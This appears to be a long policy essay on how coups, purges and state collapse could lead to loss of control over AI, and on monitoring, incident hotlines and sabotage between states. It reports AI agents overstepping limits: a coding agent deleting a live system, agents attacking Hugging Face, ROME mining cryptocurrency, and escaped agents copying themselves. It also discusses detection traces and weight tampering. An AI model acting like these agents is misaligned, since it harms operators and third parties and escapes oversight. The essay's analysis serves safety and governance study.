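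That November the US Congress approved what became the Nunn–Lugar programme, named after two senators. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* recounts their fear that somebody would seize, steal or sell the weapons if the system for guarding them broke down. Congress authorised $400 million for the first year, and by 2012 the total had passed $13 billion. The work started slowly because the United States had to negotiate a legal agreement with each country before spending money there, and because Russia was secretive about its weapons.

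Over more than 25 years, the programme deactivated up to 7,616 warheads, including all those in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. It improved security at 24 storage sites and moved warheads to safer places in more than 600 shipments. It also provided civilian work for over 22,000 former weapons scientists, who might otherwise have sold what they knew. No one is publicly known to have stolen a complete warhead, although the press reported Russian nuclear material on the black market in Western Europe.

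Model weights would be much harder to secure than nuclear warheads, because a thief can copy them without taking the original. Each warhead that left Kazakhstan for Russia meant one fewer for officials in Kazakhstan to guard. If an engineer copied a model onto a portable drive, the company's servers would look the same as before. Sending a 1-terabyte model over a data centre's 10-gigabit connection would take about 13 minutes.

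A copy of an advanced AI model is useless without an expensive server and people who know how to run it. A militia that captured a data centre would also need to keep the power and cooling on. These obstacles will shrink, and a copy that few people could use today might be easy to run in 2035. The concern is mainly about copies of models that companies keep private and of any military versions trained for hacking. A buyer can switch a model off, so selling one is not in itself a loss of control, but the buyer may not know its faults.

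The easiest part of Nunn–Lugar to repeat would be providing jobs for scientists. Foreign AI companies would hire many of the engineers without a subsidy, but this would not recover a copy of an AI system that one of them had already sold. Protecting the data centres would require the new government's consent, which it could withdraw. Russia decided in October 2012 not to extend the programme, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that some high-ranking Russians had found it humiliating to let American specialists see state secrets.

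### Nobody to order a shutdown

During the August 1991 coup in Moscow, the plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday house in Crimea, including the link he needed to authorise a nuclear launch. A broken chain of command could be more dangerous with AI agents than with nuclear missiles, because an ordinary missile stays in its silo if no order comes, while an agent that is already running keeps going until somebody stops it.

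Suppose an AI agent escaped from a military training network and began attacking foreign hospitals, a week after investigators had arrested the unit's commander. The officer on duty could cut the power, but he might not know whether the attack was a secret operation. His acting commander might not know either, and could be afraid to ask. In a coup, two rival headquarters might give the officer opposite orders.

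China's armed forces have had a very high turnover of commanders. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom Xi Jinping had officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who were missing or possibly purged. The purges affected about half of the army's 176 or so most senior posts. In February 2026, permanent appointees held only 11 of 52 key posts, and acting officers held 23. Most of the rest appeared to be vacant.

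Xi has since gone further. In August, China removed Zhang Youxia, its most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who had run the joint staff, from the state's Central Military Commission, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). In September, it expelled both from the party and the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). That left only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, on a commission that used to have seven members. Zhang Shengmin also helps oversee discipline in the army, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

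Civilian officials have been punished too. Attendance at the October meeting of the party's Central Committee was 74%, the lowest since Mao's time, according to a count by the analyst Neil Thomas cited in NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that 34 senior figures were punished. They included Jin Zhuanglong, who used to run the industry ministry, one of the bodies that regulate AI agents. Outsiders are also unsure who leads the army's regional commands. Observers inferred several of the names from the insignia on generals' uniforms, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum*.

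This evidence shows turnover in the army but doesn't establish a danger from AI. Lin and colleagues found that the purges had not significantly disrupted the army's normal work. As of February, Xi had also spared the leaders of the Cyberspace Force, which would be a likely operator of AI hacking agents. Most of China's best models belong to companies, whose engineers can shut down a server without military approval.

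The purges may have done more harm to the army's ability to handle unusual tasks. In 2024 the army launched large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of events there that Beijing disliked. In April 2025, after several of the responsible commanders had disappeared, the army took 19 days to do so, though the delay could have been political. Responding to an escaped AI agent would also be an unusual task, and Lin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the acting commanders could handle an unexpected accident or crisis. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, Thomas Christensen of Columbia University writes that newly promoted officers may have a strong incentive to tell Xi only good news.

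A purge, unlike a coup, leaves little doubt about who is in charge. If an agent escaped tomorrow, Xi could order a shutdown, but the hard part would be getting the truth to him quickly. China came closer to a split command in 1989. John Culver of the Brookings Institution recounts in the CSIS collection that senior commanders at first opposed using troops against the protesters in Beijing. Factions then fought over the army until 1992, and six of the seven regional commanders lost their posts.

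A sensible precaution would be to let any one of several people stop an AI system, but require several of them to agree before restarting it. Rulers who fear a coup may not like this, because an officer who can switch off an AI surveillance system in an emergency can also switch it off to help plotters.

### Skipping the tests

A ruler who thinks he could lose power within weeks has little reason to wait three months for safety tests. If he has just arrested half of his security chiefs, he may also prefer to replace them with AI systems rather than with other ambitious officials.

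Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) make a similar argument about war in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They cover every conflict except wars between great powers, so a civil war in China would count. They ask whether more of these conflicts would lead to war between great powers, worsen catastrophic terrorism or increase the harm from loss of control over AI. They judge the first two likely, using a probability scale from British intelligence. This rating expresses their confidence that the risk would rise, not how much it would rise. They call the link to loss of control the most speculative of the three and give it no probability.

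| What conflict might do | How this could lead to loss of control | Grade given by Kempkey and colleagues | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry deployment | Leaders use AI before anyone has made it safe | Plausible but highly conditional | In danger, they may prefer systems they know are reliable |
| Give AI more authority | AI does the work of depleted staff, with less supervision | Plausible but context-dependent | AI may help officials instead of replacing them |
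| Hinder detection and shutdown | Fighting hides a failure, or keeps people from reaching the system | The most speculative | Satellites and AI monitoring may make war zones easier to observe |

The row on shutdown describes a problem similar to split command. In a war zone, there may be nobody with both undisputed authority over a data centre and safe access to it.

The argument about authority is strongest for fragile states worn down by long wars, as Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge. None of these states builds frontier models, though they can download Chinese ones. The argument also holds only if the people fighting obtain AI capable enough to be dangerous. For a country like China, which already has such AI, the main uncertainty is how its leaders would behave under threat. The Chinese officers who wrote about unreliable AI feared it would fire on their own side, and that fear should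 be greater in a war. A ruler who expects betrayal may also distrust the engineers who would install the AI.

### When the AI fails first

An AI failure could bring down a government that had seemed stable. No AI system has done this, but financial failures have. In Albania, much of the population had put savings into pyramid schemes, which collapsed in early 1997. The government lost control of large parts of the country, and crowds looted more than half a million weapons from army depots. Albania also had chemical weapons, which the Nunn–Lugar programme later helped to destroy.

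An AI agent could set off a similar crisis if it ran a country's payments and wrongly froze millions of accounts, or if it sent police to arrest thousands of innocent people. The government would find it hard to blame anyone else if it had boasted about its AI.

However, most regimes survive much worse. Tens of millions of people starved in the Great Leap Forward, and the Chinese Communist Party stayed in power. When rural banks in Henan province froze deposits in 2022, customers came to protest, and local officials turned more than 1,300 people's Covid health codes red to restrict their movements. The authorities punished a few officials, and the protests never threatened the national government. Gorbachev wrote that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse, but the collapse came more than five years after the accident, and the Soviet economy was in trouble before it.

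Political upheaval is most dangerous in countries with nuclear weapons. When Albania's government collapsed in 1997, looters took rifles from army depots, and a similar collapse in Russia or North Korea might let them take nuclear warheads. Leaders could also mistake an accident for an attack. If an AI agent accidentally cut off Moscow's electricity, Russian generals might blame an American cyberattack and switch on Perimeter, a system built to launch a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders are dead.

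### American computing in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies are unusual because they host computing that American companies design and often run. The largest project is a planned data-centre complex in the United Arab Emirates that would need 5 gigawatts of power, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. At the report's estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, the full complex would cost at least $250 billion. Officials said OpenAI would be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity, but by September 2026 it had not signed a lease. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* reports that Microsoft plans to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and Amazon more than $5.3 billion in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026.

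The Trump administration gave the UAE the same access to advanced chips as European countries. When the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, it said the companies would have to meet security and reporting requirements. American export licences are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the details of those requirements.

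A licence would be of limited use after a palace coup, because a new ruler with soldiers in the data centre would control the machines regardless of the licence's terms. An American company could remotely cut off the ruler's access to its software. It could also keep its models' weights encrypted, though researchers with physical access to servers have broken some protections of this kind.

The 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf came from abroad. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to an Amazon notice quoted in *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That article leaves open whether Iran targeted the sites deliberately, but the Wall Street Journal describes them as deliberate targets.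 Banking apps and company systems in the region stopped working. More than six months later the damaged sites were still mostly offline, and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers had permanently lost data.

These were ordinary cloud data centres, much smaller than those planned for AI, and both governments stayed in power. The strikes put computers out of action but did not cause anyone to lose control of an AI system. But Hindustan Times reports that the UAE, which usually has strict rules about where domestic companies keep data, let some organisations move their data abroad. A government in a similar emergency might also let companies move model weights, which would be easier to steal during a hurried transfer.

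### Why a stable regime may be worse

The damage in the Gulf fits the main counterargument, that upheaval usually slows technical programmes. Training a frontier model takes months of steady electricity, thousands of working chips and staff who come to work every day. After 1991 Russia could barely pay its scientists and abandoned the Soviet space shuttle. But rulers can sometimes protect a favourite project. China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, when its universities had stopped admitting students.

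A regime that lasts has more time to build dangerous AI and to replace the people who might refuse its orders. A hypothetical 1% chance of a serious failure each year becomes a 26% chance over 30 years. A single year of upheaval would be as dangerous only if the chance of failure that year were 26%, and if the upheaval ended the programme, it would also remove the risk from later years. In the CSIS collection, Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University suggests that the purges in the Chinese army are disruptive now but could later give Xi better-educated and more confident commanders.

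A regime can last for decades and then collapse, as the Soviet Union did. The longer it lasts, the more capable its AI systems will be when its successors fight over them.

### A drill with the boss missing

The fear that political upheaval could lead to a loss of control over AI would be much more credible if engineers sold a private model's weights during a crisis, or if a faction captured a data centre and kept the models running for its own use. It would be less credible if several governments with large data centres fell and the machines simply shut down.

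Researchers could examine the argument about skipped tests without waiting for a coup, by comparing how long armies tested AI systems before and during a war in any country that would share its records. If testing took as long or longer during the war, Kempkey and colleagues' worry about hasty deployment would look weaker.

Developers could run drills to test how they would respond under split command. On a random night, a company could tell its duty engineer that an agent had escaped and that neither the chief executive nor the regulator could be reached, then time how long the engineer took to stop it. A coup would matter much less if this took ten minutes, but an engineer who spent the night looking for someone senior enough to give permission would have exposed a problem that exists even under a stable government.

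## Whether other states could detect a failure or intervene

If an AI agent escaped its operators' control in an authoritarian state, other countries would have to know about it before they could protect themselves. They would probably notice an agent that attacked systems abroad, though they might not know whose it was, but they would have very little chance of noticing one that was still inside a closed military network. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have not published the terms. One proposal for stopping a dangerous project from outside is to threaten to sabotage it, but sabotage could itself cause a loss of control.

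### Watching from outside

*Signals in the Noise* proposes using open-source intelligence, meaning evidence that people can gather without secret access, to look for runaway AI. It draws on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and AI safety.

The paper considers two types of runaway agent: one that escapes and acquires money and computing power, and one that works inside the institution that deployed it but goes beyond what its operators intended. The paper treats the institutional type as more urgent, because AI systems can already behave this way. In its example, from December 2025, an Amazon coding agent was given a routine bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

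Analysts would collect conversations with AI systems that users had posted online and check them for deception or disobedience. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents this way. Analysts would also search public internet records for signs that an agent had made unexpected connections or copied itself to new servers. Finally, they would compare what an agent told its operators with what it did.

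The paper lists 12 traces and rates how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal. The table below shows six of them. The last column is inferred from how each trace works.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Use against a closed military programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published conversations that show disobedience or manipulation | High | High | None, unless somebody leaked them |
| An agent that does far more than its task requires | High | High | Little, until it acted on outside systems |
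| Traffic to the companies that run large models | Medium | High | Little, if the army ran the model itself |
| Unexpected connections, or copies on new servers | Low, but high for a regulator with access to private data | High | The best chance, but only after an escape |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium | Some, for learning that a programme exists |
| Activity too fast or continuous for a person | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate | Little |

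The paper describes monitoring traffic to the companies that run large models as the most promising way to detect a failure. Few companies have the computers to run a frontier model, so an agent that depends on such a model has to keep contacting their servers. However, cloud companies hold most of the records of this traffic. The paper says outsiders could pursue its main methods without help from AI companies or intelligence agencies, but its ratings suggest that outsiders would often need help from cloud companies or a regulator.

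False alarms would be another problem. Suppose a monitor checked a million rented servers, ten of which hosted a runaway agent. If it caught nine of the ten but also wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the other servers, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Investigators would have to check every alert, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real.

*Signals in the Noise* acknowledges that analysts cannot use open sources to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Nobody has tested its methods on a confirmed case, because there hasn't been one. It also warns that outsiders will see less as more organisations run AI on their own machines.

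A military programme would run its models on its own servers, where they would send no traffic to a cloud company. The Chinese army has asked for DeepSeek and Qwen models that run this way. Intelligence agencies can do more than public researchers, for example by intercepting messages or recruiting an engineer. Satellites can show how big a data centre is, but not whether the models inside it are following instructions.

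The first evidence of a loss of control would probably come from a victim. Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model was responsible. If an agent broke into the computer systems of one hospital in each of five countries, each hospital might take it for an ordinary cyberattack. Somebody would have to compare the five cases to notice that the intruder had used the same methods in each. The paper proposes an international monitoring network, independent of AI developers and of any single country, that could make such comparisons.

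### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Other states would learn of a failure much sooner if the state responsible told them. American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The delegations issued no joint statement, and Joe Biden left office without a second round of talks. He and Xi Jinping did agree on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024.

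The US and Chinese governments launched a new dialogue on AI around Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. In September their teams discussed AI during trade consultations and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led this first round, according to a Taiwanese report, United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way").

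On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical, but the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both governments also promised another round of the dialogue, which the Americans expected by November and the Chinese in November.

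United Daily News gave the date of the meeting as 27 November, but no public report of it seems to have appeared by 4 December. The meeting may have happened quietly or been postponed, and there is no sign that it settled how the channel would work.

Before the US–China AI talks were due, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), argued that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements could prevent some failures, whereas a hotline helps only after one has happened. But rules that applied only at release would miss failures during testing, such as the attack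 on Hugging Face.

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". This was a notable change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

Other disputes between the United States and China can still hinder cooperation. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).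 Such remarks might make Chinese officials hesitate to report that a Chinese model had gone wrong.

### The call that China declined

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The United States said the balloon was used for spying, and China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defense ministry later said the Americans' decision to shoot down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

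The United States and China agreed on a direct defence telephone link in 2008, so they did not lack the equipment to communicate. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained that on the few occasions when Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. Chinese officials may have needed the leadership's permission to speak, or may have stayed silent to show displeasure.

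In an AI incident, both governments might urgently want the agent stopped, because it could keep copying itself during a week's delay that would matter little for a balloon already in the sea. But the call would probably come when each government suspected the other of an attack, which is when Beijing has been least willing to talk.

### What a working channel would need

The governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

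States would first have to agree on which incidents to report. Reporting every control failure would make the channel useless, because at DeepSeek's 3 million sandboxes a day, even one failure per million would produce three alerts a day. A more useful rule would require an alert when an agent had entered an outside system without permission, or when its operators could not account for every copy. Under this rule, the White House would have had to tell Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face, although the victim was American, because the agents had reached the open internet and could have attacked anyone.

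Countries could notify each other of AI failures as they do of airliner crashes. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, rejected a general slowdown but suggested applying aviation-style safety standards and mandatory incident reports to AI, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* ("Chinese experts oppose OpenAI and Anthropic's call to slow AI"). International aviation rules require the country where an airliner crashes to notify the country that designed it, among others. The same rule for AI would help with open-weight models. If a copy of GLM-5.2 in Toronto began attacking other systems, Canada would tell China, and the model's developer, Z.ai, could warn its other users.

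The governments would also need to agree on a reporting deadline and when it starts to run. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union and other countries agreed to a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents "forthwith" if the radiation could affect another country. For AI, a short first warning within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion would be better than a full report a month later. But a deadline only helps once someone has noticed the failure, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach. China's domestic rules require very fast reports of some cyber incidents, so Beijing may learn of a failure within hours and still have to decide whether to tell anyone else.

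Someone competent then has to answer. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed day and night and exchange notifications in standard formats. The publicly named leaders of the AI dialogue are economic officials. A Treasury official in Washington could not stop an OpenAI agent, and a trade official in Beijing may not be able to find out what happened on a military network. Each duty office would need a list of people at companies, regulators and the armed forces who could investigate at once and order a shutdown.

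Military incidents would be the hardest to include in an AI agreement. The nuclear convention lets governments decide whether to report accidents involving weapons, and an AI agreement might well do the same. One solution would be to allow warnings that contain only what other countries need to defend themselves, such as the agent's internet addresses, the passwords it has stolen and how it broke in. The sender would not have to say which unit built the agent, though the recipient might guess. The recipient could start blocking the agent straight away.

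*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow send each other test messages every hour. If Chinese and American duty officers exchanged a routine message every morning, an unanswered message would stand out, and answering a real alert would require less political courage.

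### Stopping an agent at the border

A country can defend its own networks without the other government's permission. Once investigators knew what to look for, internet companies could block the agent's traffic, cloud companies could close the accounts it uses, and banks could freeze its money. Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents from its systems before OpenAI told it whose they were.

These measures are most effective against a large model, because it needs expensive servers that can be rented in only a limited number of places. They would work poorly against an agent that ran on stolen hardware in many countries. They also would not stop the original agent. If it were still running in a military data centre, it could keep looking for new ways in, and only its own government could shut it down without violence.

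### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival could endanger everyone if it lost control of the technology and dominate everyone else if it kept control. A government that expected sabotage would therefore have less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

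Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which states could sabotage each other's AI projects. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. A state would first spy on a rival's project. It could then tamper with the training data or the weights, so that the model turned out badly and nobody knew why. If that failed, it could openly attack the power supply or the cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre, though they think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

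The idea also applies to the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to argue against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, because they think China would notice and try to stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that spies could learn a lot about most AI companies through a single flaw in their office chat software or their employees' phones. They also say that burying a large data centre out of reach of missiles would be slow and expensive. The long outages after the 2026 Gulf drone strikes support the second point.

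Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, is more doubtful in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and buildings, but a better algorithm might produce a sudden leap in capability without more of either. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spying alone. Inspections would make the proposal much safer, but an authoritarian government that hides its military AI from its own people is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

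Sabotage is better at delaying a model than at stopping one that has already escaped, because a training run needs one very large site or a few connected ones, while the finished model can be in many places. An attacker with an 80% chance of disabling each site would have about a 51% chance of disabling all of three sites and an 11% chance of disabling all of ten, assuming the attempts were independent.

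An attack that delayed an AI project could also drive it into secrecy. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. A more secret AI project would be harder for outsiders to watch, and its staff would have fewer people to ask for help.

Sabotage by another state could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Cutting a data centre's electricity stops everything inside it, but tampering with a model's weights produces a faulty model that its developers may still deploy. That fault might be more dangerous than an honest mistake, because the attacker would have tried to hide it. An intruder could also accidentally disable the firewall or monitoring tool that was containing an agent. Alibaba discovered ROME's cryptocurrency mining only because its firewall was working.

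Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would be worse, and that the threat of attack should make most attacks unnecessary. This is reasonable if the alternative is superintelligence that nobody can control. However, states would still have to choose between quiet tampering, which is less likely to start a war but more likely to produce a badly behaved model, and cutting the power, which is better for control but much easier to recognise as an attack.

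Sabotaging another state's AI project could start a war. Russia's published nuclear policy allows a nuclear response to an attack on critical sites if the damage would disrupt its nuclear forces. North Korea's law requires a strike if its nuclear command is in danger. If hackers entered a military network to disable an AI project, the officers on duty could easily think the hackers were attacking the country's nuclear missiles.

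Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out in advance what they would attack and how, so that nobody mistakes sabotage of an AI project for the start of a wider war. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities. But they say that, like nuclear deterrence, their system requires that only rational actors control dangerous AI. This seriously limits the system when a ruler is surrounded by frightened subordinates or a country is in the middle of a coup.

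The threat of sabotage could also make ordinary accidents more dangerous. If governments were known to sabotage one another's AI, a ruler whose AI agent shut down part of the power grid by mistake would have an obvious reason to suspect a foreign government. His engineers would have a strong incentive to encourage that suspicion to avoid admitting fault.

The threat of sabotage might deter a government from deliberately racing to superintelligence, but it is much less suited to preventing a failure that the government also wants to avoid. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of loss of control as medium in a world that relies on such threats. The threat also discourages incident reporting, because a state that expects to be bombed or hacked if it reports a runaway model has good reason to keep quiet, just as officials who must keep deaths below a ceiling have a reason to underreport them.

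### Helping a rival to be careful

Outsiders could instead help make a failure less likely. Researchers from both China and the United States contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus. It compares AI developers to rival aircraft manufacturers, which share safety information because a crash is bad for all of them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists loss-of-control assessment among its shared research priorities.

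The main objection is that a safety method can make a rival's AI more powerful. For example, alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. The method made models more obedient, but it also made ChatGPT a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. A fix for reward hacking would likewise make AI both safer and more useful, since an agent that stops cheating does more useful work, and it could also make a dictator's AI more loyal.

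*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work on AI safety would advance a rival's capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. It argues that methods for verifying agreements and shared protocols for good practice are among the more suitable areas for cooperation. A design for a secure sandbox, for instance, would do little to make a model more capable. Training methods are riskier to share. So are detailed tests for dangerous abilities, because a developer could train a model on the questions.

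The United States has helped an unstable state guard dangerous technology before. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan, then under the military ruler Pervez Musharraf, secure its nuclear weapons. The help included training and equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. The United States did not share the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of American weapons, partly to protect its secrets. Pakistani officials also feared that American technology might contain a hidden way to disable Pakistan's weapons.

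China would be just as suspicious of American monitoring software on its AI servers, and it would be right to check. Publishing the code, as Britain does with Inspect and METR does with Hawk, would help because Chinese engineers could examine it and run their own version.

The United States and China could begin joint testing without either giving up a secret. Their testers could meet in Singapore, agree on a set of tasks with clear limits, and run them on Kimi K3 and one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Each team would see how the other decides that an agent has exceeded its limits. The two countries would have to agree on this anyway before the incident channel could work. The test would not directly reveal anything about military models, but Chinese testers could later use the same method on systems that are closed to foreigners.
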